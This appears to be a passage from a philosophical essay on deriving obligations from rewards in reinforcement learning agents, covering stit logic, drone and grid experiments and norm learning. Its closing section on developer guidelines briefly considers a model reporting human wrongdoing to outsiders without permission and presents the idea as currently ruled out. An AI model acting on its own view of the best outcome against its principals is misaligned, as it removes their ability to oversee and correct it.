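Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also prove that their ought obeys the laws of standard deontic logic and that an agent's duties never conflict. Their formula for "ought implies can" needs correcting, however. They write that if an agent ought to see to it that A, then the agent sees to it that A, which, read literally, means that agents never fail in their duties. This is false in their own example, where the agent ought to take K2 but can take K1. Their proof establishes only that some available action guarantees A, which is the principle they need.

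### Checking an agent for obligations

Since an MDP is finite, a computer can check whether an agent has a given obligation. The 2022 program first finds the actions with the highest Q. For each one, it builds a model in which that action is the agent's only possible first move, and passes the model to PRISM, an existing tool for verifying probabilistic systems. If A holds in every such model, the agent has the obligation.

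Knowing which obligations to ask about is harder. There can be more than 100,000 short formulas, and most of the obligations they express are trivial. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tested their method on a small grid in which an agent has to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. Each move succeeds 70 per cent of the time and otherwise sends the agent in one of the other directions. One obligation the program found concerned the probability of staying in a particular square until reaching the cliff. That square was a wall, so the agent could never be in it, and the obligation was as trivial as Albert's duty to see to it that two and two make four.

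They therefore added a search that learns from a designer's ratings which obligations she finds interesting. In a pilot study, four graduate students in computer science rated ten random obligations and then twenty more that the search proposed. Finally, each rated a mixture of ten obligations chosen by the trained search and ten random ones from 0 to 100. The chosen obligations averaged 66 and the random ones 13.

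With four participants, the study shows only that the search can pick up what a person wants to see. It did not test whether the obligations were morally sound, and Shea-Blymyer and Abbas note that the grid has no ethical content. One obligation that raters liked required the agent to have a good chance of reaching the goal, but the agent would satisfy it whatever its first action was, so this result describes the environment as much as the agent.

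### The professor as a decision process

The Q in these definitions assumes that the agent will make the best choice later, as possibilists do. If we model Professor Procrastinate as an MDP with the same values as before and no discounting, accepting has a Q of 10, because he could go on to write the review, and declining has a Q of 5. So by these definitions he ought to accept.

Reinforcement learning also uses another Q, which measures the value of taking an action and then following a particular policy. Makarova and Abbas use this version in their algorithm. Suppose the professor writes one promised review in five. Accepting is then worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2, which is less than 5, so he ought to decline. Both calculations use the same reward and differ only in what they assume about his later conduct.

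The right assumption for a learning agent depends on whether its later behaviour can still change. If training will also improve what the professor does after accepting, he will learn to write the review, and accepting will then be worth 10. If his habits are fixed and we can change only his reply to the editor, the relevant figure is 2. This is close to Portmore's distinction between what an agent can settle now and what it can't. Learning can also stall. Suppose the professor's present policy is to decline and, if he ever did accept, to put off writing. Changing only his reply would make the outcome worse, and changing only his writing habits would make no difference, since he never accepts. A learner that changed one thing at a time, and kept only changes that improved the overall result, would never find the better policy of accepting and writing the review.

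The discount factor also affects his duty. It is partly a technical device that keeps infinite sums finite, and designers often choose a value close to 1. With a factor of 0.99, a good review that arrives 69 steps later than the mediocre one is discounted to slightly less than half its value. The professor then ought to decline, even if he is certain to write. Designers who want to know an agent's obligations would have to defend a number that they may have chosen for mathematical convenience.

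Another oddity of the 2022 definition is that it ranks accepting first because the professor could go on to write, but does not imply that he ought to see to it that he writes, since accepting leaves both later choices open. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, removed this mismatch by adding strategic oughts of the kind Horty had defined. An agent strategically ought to see to it that A when every optimal policy guarantees A. The professor's only optimal policy is to accept and write, so he strategically ought to do both.

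The 2024 program for checking strategic oughts took about 25 seconds per obligation on an MDP with 50,000 states that models a cart balancing a pole. If several policies are equally good, the program picks one and checks only that, which can change the answer. When Ruth has an even chance of winning, for example, gambling and refraining are equally good and she has no duty either way, but the program would pick one and report it as her obligation. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas say that it could check all the optimal policies, as their definition requires.

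### A drone and a playground

In the main experiment of 2024, a drone carries biohazardous material across a windy city to a hospital. The drone earns 10 points at the hospital and loses one point for every other square it enters. The shortest route passes a playground, which the designers want the drone to avoid with a probability of at least 0.75. The best policy for the reward alone has an expected value of 142 but almost never avoids the playground.

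Shea-Blymyer and Abbas compared three ways of modifying that policy:

- They mixed it with the most cautious policy in varying proportions. No mixture that met the threshold did better than the cautious policy on its own.
- They adjusted it to increase expected reward and the chance of avoiding the playground at the same time. The chance rose to almost 1, while expected reward fell to a little under 110.
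- They increased the chance of avoiding the playground whenever it was below 0.75, and increased expected reward otherwise. The chance settled around 0.75, and expected reward was almost 120.

The last method gives up less reward because it provides no more safety than the designers asked for. That may not be enough, since a threshold of 0.75 allows the drone to cross the playground on one flight in four. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas say the threshold should in practice come from an analysis of the risks the people affected are willing to accept.

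The experiment gives less support to the idea that obligations come from rewards. By the definition of the strategic ought, the drone ought to see to whatever its reward-maximising policy guarantees, and that policy nearly always takes it over the playground. So the drone has no strategic obligation to avoid the playground. If anything, it has an obligation to make avoiding it unlikely. The modified policy meets a requirement that the designers added without changing the reward. The 2024 paper uses the same symbol for this requirement as for the obligations it derives from rewards, but the two have different sources and conflict in this case.

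In another experiment, agents explored random grids while a "shield" blocked any action that would break a rule. Agents that learned only from reward never broke the rule in training, but the rule did not affect what they learned to do. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas found that without the shield, these agents' chance of complying would be below 0.2 on average.

The 2024 paper also shows how an obligation can change when something goes wrong. When the reward at a checkpoint is high, the drone ought to make it at least 70 per cent likely that it reaches the checkpoint next. If it slips north instead, it ought to head back to the start and try again. This second duty resembles Anne's duty to call her aunt when she has not flown. But Anne chose to stay at home, whereas the drone may have fulfilled its first duty, which was only to make success likely enough, and still been blown off course.

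### Keeping the norm apart from the mission

Makarova and Abbas use the reward to represent only the agent's mission, such as getting somewhere quickly, and a separate formula to represent the norm, such as "with probability at least 0.85, reach the goal without first entering the hazard". The agent should follow the policy that earns the most reward among those that satisfy the formula.

Their algorithm starts from a policy that satisfies the norm and goes through the states one at a time. In each state, it switches to a different action if that increases the expected reward and keeps the probability of compliance high enough. They prove that the algorithm ends with a policy that satisfies the norm and can't be improved by any permitted change in a single state. This policy is a local optimum, so changing the actions in several states at once may still produce a better one.

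Even in a grid with only six states, the algorithm stopped at a policy with an expected value of 26.03, while the best policy that complied with one norm had a value of 78.71. Makarova and Abbas then let the algorithm occasionally try random permitted actions. For the norm about the hazard, the best setting reached the global optimum in 42 of 100 runs.

This approach assumes that somebody already knows what the norm is. Makarova and Abbas have a practical reason for assuming this, which they illustrate with a home care robot that reminds a woman to take her medication, helps her to shower and makes her breakfast. Rewarding the robot for finishing quickly is easy. But breakfast should usually follow the shower, medication should follow breakfast except on fasting days, and the woman may linger over her coffee. These norms are much easier to state than to encode as rewards that produce the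 right behaviour in every case.

### The circle from "best" to "best"

Separating the norm from the reward also raises a problem for the theory. In stit logic, an obligation is supposed to come from the value of histories. If the robot has an obligation about breakfast, there should be some ranking on which the best actions respect it. Makarova and Abbas call the reward that would produce this ranking the deontic reward, and admit that they do not have it. Trying to supply it leads in a circle:

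1. The agent ought to satisfy the norm because it does so whenever it acts optimally for the deontic reward.
2. For some norms, there may be no reward on single steps that has this effect. Other researchers have proved this for a related logic, and Makarova and Abbas suspect that it is true of theirs.
3. We would then have to assign values directly to whole histories.
4. To do that, we need a criterion for which histories are best, and the obvious way to state it is to write down the norm.

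Makarova and Abbas conclude that a deontic reward now seems unnecessary, which goes against the basic premise that obligations in stit logic come from utilities. The surgeon example was similarly circular, because consequentialisers can identify his best outcome only if they already know that he may not kill his visitor.

The circularity is harmless if we use the ranking only to represent a norm that we accept for other reasons, but it is a problem if we use the ranking to work out what the norm should be. The drone's designers could add a large penalty for entering the playground, and a program could then derive an obligation to avoid it. That obligation would only restate the designers' own decision. If they choose the reward without thinking about the playground, the derived obligation is new to them, but there is no reason to expect that the drone should follow it.

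A logician can also drop the values. *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic*, from 2026, starts from ideal histories rather than numbers, partly because the utilitarian version makes it cumbersome to accommodate the many readings of "ought implies can". This avoids the circle because it leaves unexplained why some histories are ideal. Cignarale (2026), in *From Actions to Obligations*, stays closer to Expected Act Utilitarianism. His logic derives obligations from the actions with the highest expected "deontic value", which combines how desirable outcomes are with how likely they are, and he applies it to the miners case. It is designed for several agents with incomplete information, which an ordinary MDP leaves out. But someone still has to specify how desirable each outcome is, and the logic doesn't explain where those values come from.

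### What a single reward cannot express

Whether designers could avoid separate norms by choosing the reward more carefully depends on what a reward can express. Most work in the field uses Markov rewards, which are single numbers that depend on the agent's present state and action, not on how the agent reached that state.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that some simple requirements can't be expressed by any Markov reward. One of its examples has two states with two actions in each, which gives four policies, three of them acceptable. Suppose a robot goes into the kitchen and then the bathroom, and can clean or skip each room. It may skip either room, but not both. We want a reward that makes the three acceptable policies equally good and the fourth worse. If cleaning both rooms and skipping only the kitchen are both optimal, then skipping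 the kitchen doesn't reduce the total reward. By the same reasoning, neither does skipping the bathroom. So skipping both doesn't reduce it either, and the unacceptable policy is optimal too.

A reward of one point for each room cleaned puts the four policies in an acceptable order, with skipping both rooms last. But the only optimal policy is then to clean both rooms. If we read the robot's obligations off this reward, it ought to clean both, although it was permitted to skip one. The designer could solve this by having the bathroom state record whether the kitchen is clean. For more complicated norms, the states might have to record a great deal of the past.

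Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that we can always find a reward that makes one chosen policy optimal, provided that the policy always takes the same action in the same state. A defender of rewards may take comfort from this. But in a complicated environment it is often impossible to find the optimal policy, so the reward also has to rank the others correctly. When they require this, they find that several familiar kinds of task almost never have a suitable reward:

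- Some tasks combine several aims. A single reward can combine them only by adding them up with fixed weights. It cannot give one aim absolute priority over another, or maximise one as long as another reaches a threshold, except in degenerate cases.
- Some tasks call for caution. We may prefer a policy that reliably earns 5 to one that earns 11 half the time and otherwise nothing, although the risky policy earns 5.5 on average.
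- Some tasks depend on what the agent could have done. An example is the instruction that the agent should always be able to return to where it started.

Each of these has a counterpart in the moral debates. A constraint, such as the rule against killing the surgeon's visitor, takes priority over benefits rather than being weighed against them. Horton's rescuer does wrong in saving only one child because she could have saved both at no further cost. Knowing what happened is not enough to tell whether she acted wrongly, because that also depends on what else she could have done.

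These results concern only rewards of a particular form. A ranking of whole histories, or of histories together with their alternatives, may still capture moral requirements of this kind. But a designer who trains an agent on an ordinary reward cannot assume that the obligations we read off that reward will include the constraint she intended.

### What kind of "ought" this is

It would therefore be a mistake to treat the derived obligations as moral ones. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas say that their logic is not committed to any ethical framework, and that "utilitarian" in its name refers only to the way it evaluates histories. If a designer rewarded a nurse robot for frightening patients, the logic would validly derive an "obligation" for the robot to frighten them.

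Shea-Blymyer and Abbas intend to use these obligations differently, to make explicit the values in a reward function, which may be hard to see in its numbers. In one of their examples, a designer checks that her nurse robot is obliged to help a patient, then discovers that it is also obliged to speed away afterwards at least 40 per cent of the time. This gives her a reason to change the reward, but it doesn't give the robot a reason to speed. It seems best to understand these obligations as descriptions of the values in the reward, which makes them useful even though they have no moral authority.

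They also describe the obligations as what the agent is trying to achieve, which needs qualification. The definition concerns the optimal policy, but training may produce a worse one. If the nurse robot has learned its task badly, it may never speed away, even though its reward implies that it ought to do so at least 40 per cent of the time. Makarova and Abbas's algorithm missed the best policy in most runs on a grid with six states, so we cannot assume that an agent will find the best policy in larger problems. To predict what a trained agent will do, we have to examine the policy it learned.

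The definition is also as strict as Moore's maximising premise. If an action's Q is even a hundredth of a point higher than that of every alternative, that action is obligatory and all the others are prohibited. Designers rarely intend such fine distinctions. A designer may set a penalty of one point per square only to discourage the drone from wandering, not to forbid every route that is one step longer than necessary.

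### Norms from a rulebook or from observation

Other researchers, such as Neufeld (2023) in *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, supply norms as a separate set of rules instead of deriving them from a reward. Neufeld asks only how to make an agent comply with a given set of norms, whether ethical, legal or social, and explicitly avoids claiming to design ethical agents.

The main program in her system, the Normative Supervisor, translates the agent's situation and the rules into a logic that allows exceptions. It can then remove actions that would break a rule before the agent chooses. If every action would break one, it selects a lesser evil. A second method trains the agent on two rewards, one for its task and one that punishes violations. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) describes this method and calls the combined model a "compliance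 MDP". Neufeld tested both methods on agents playing simple computer games and found that both worked but had flaws, and that they worked best together.

Punishing violations again represents the norm as a number, but the direction of explanation differs from that in Expected Act Utilitarianism. An action gets a penalty because it breaks a rule, and we can consult the rule to see why. The rule also determines what counts as a violation when the agent has learned badly.

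An agent might learn unwritten norms by watching others. Scheutz and Little, in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, tried this in a simulated supermarket. Their learner assumes that everyone it observes complies with the norms. If it sees only one action in a given state, it treats that action as obligatory. If it sees several, it treats each as permitted and everything else as forbidden.

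In one task, the learner had to find the shopping baskets. After 1,000 demonstrations, it had found an obligatory action for 278 of the 349 states where it might have to act. With so few choices left, it completed the task almost every time from the start, while an ordinary learner needed about 1,500 rounds of training to perform well. It also committed no violations, but every action in this shop had its intended effect. If actions sometimes had unintended effects, the learner might end up in a state that appeared in none of the demonstrations, and it would not have learned which actions were allowed there.

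The speed comes from a very strict reading of the evidence. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an action the learner records as obligatory may only be the best one. This was especially likely in their experiment because the shoppers the learner observed were themselves reinforcement learning agents. They earned 1,000 points for reaching the baskets and lost one point per step and 50 per violation. If a shopper always turns left at the end of an aisle, the learner records an obligation, whether the shopper is avoiding a collision or just taking the shortest route.

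The more general norms the learner inferred have the same problem. It concluded from two complete shopping trips that shoppers are obliged to get a basket, put food in it, pay and leave. Paying for what you take is a norm, but most shops let you carry a single carton of milk to the till in your hand. Observing what people do is not enough to distinguish what they must do from what they find it best to do. This is the gap between steps 4 and 5 again, which the learner bridges here by assumption.

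### What developers tell their models

All these methods need a list of states and transition probabilities. Developers of general-purpose language models have no such list for the conversations and tasks their models will encounter, and have instead published prose descriptions of how the models should behave. These documents have to address directly the inference from an outcome being best to an obligation to bring it about, since a capable model can form a view about which outcome would be best and may be able to bring it about.

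The late 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell the model to consider the goal of benefiting humanity when it interprets its instructions, but never to act solely to benefit humanity unless somebody has told it to. They also rule out enforcing law or morality as a goal of its own. So the model may not pursue an outcome just because it concludes that the outcome would be best. It needs an instruction, which plays the same part as a role or a promise did in deciding who should clear the fallen tree.

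Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on the model's own judgment. It asks the model to weigh benefits and harms when deciding how to help, but also to keep a very strong preference for conventional behaviour and to treat an argument for violating widely shared norms as a sign that its reasoning has gone wrong. A model that disagrees with a task may raise concerns or decline to take part. Like Nozick's constraint against killing, the constitution's absolute prohibitions restrict what the model itself does and are not goals for it to promote. For example, the model must not help anyone build a biological weapon, but this prohibition gives it no general mandate to stop other people from building one.

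The constitution accepts that a model might in principle be justified in reporting severe human wrongdoing to outsiders without permission, once it had exhausted other options. This leaves open that acting on a view of the best outcome could sometimes be right. But the constitution tells the model to treat such reporting as practically ruled out for now, because Anthropic does not think the model's judgment is good enough yet and mistakes could do serious harm. This reason concerns the model's evidence, so someone who accepted Moore's maximising premise could give the same advice and withdraw it once the model's judgment had become reliable. A defender of constraints would want some of the restrictions to remain even then.
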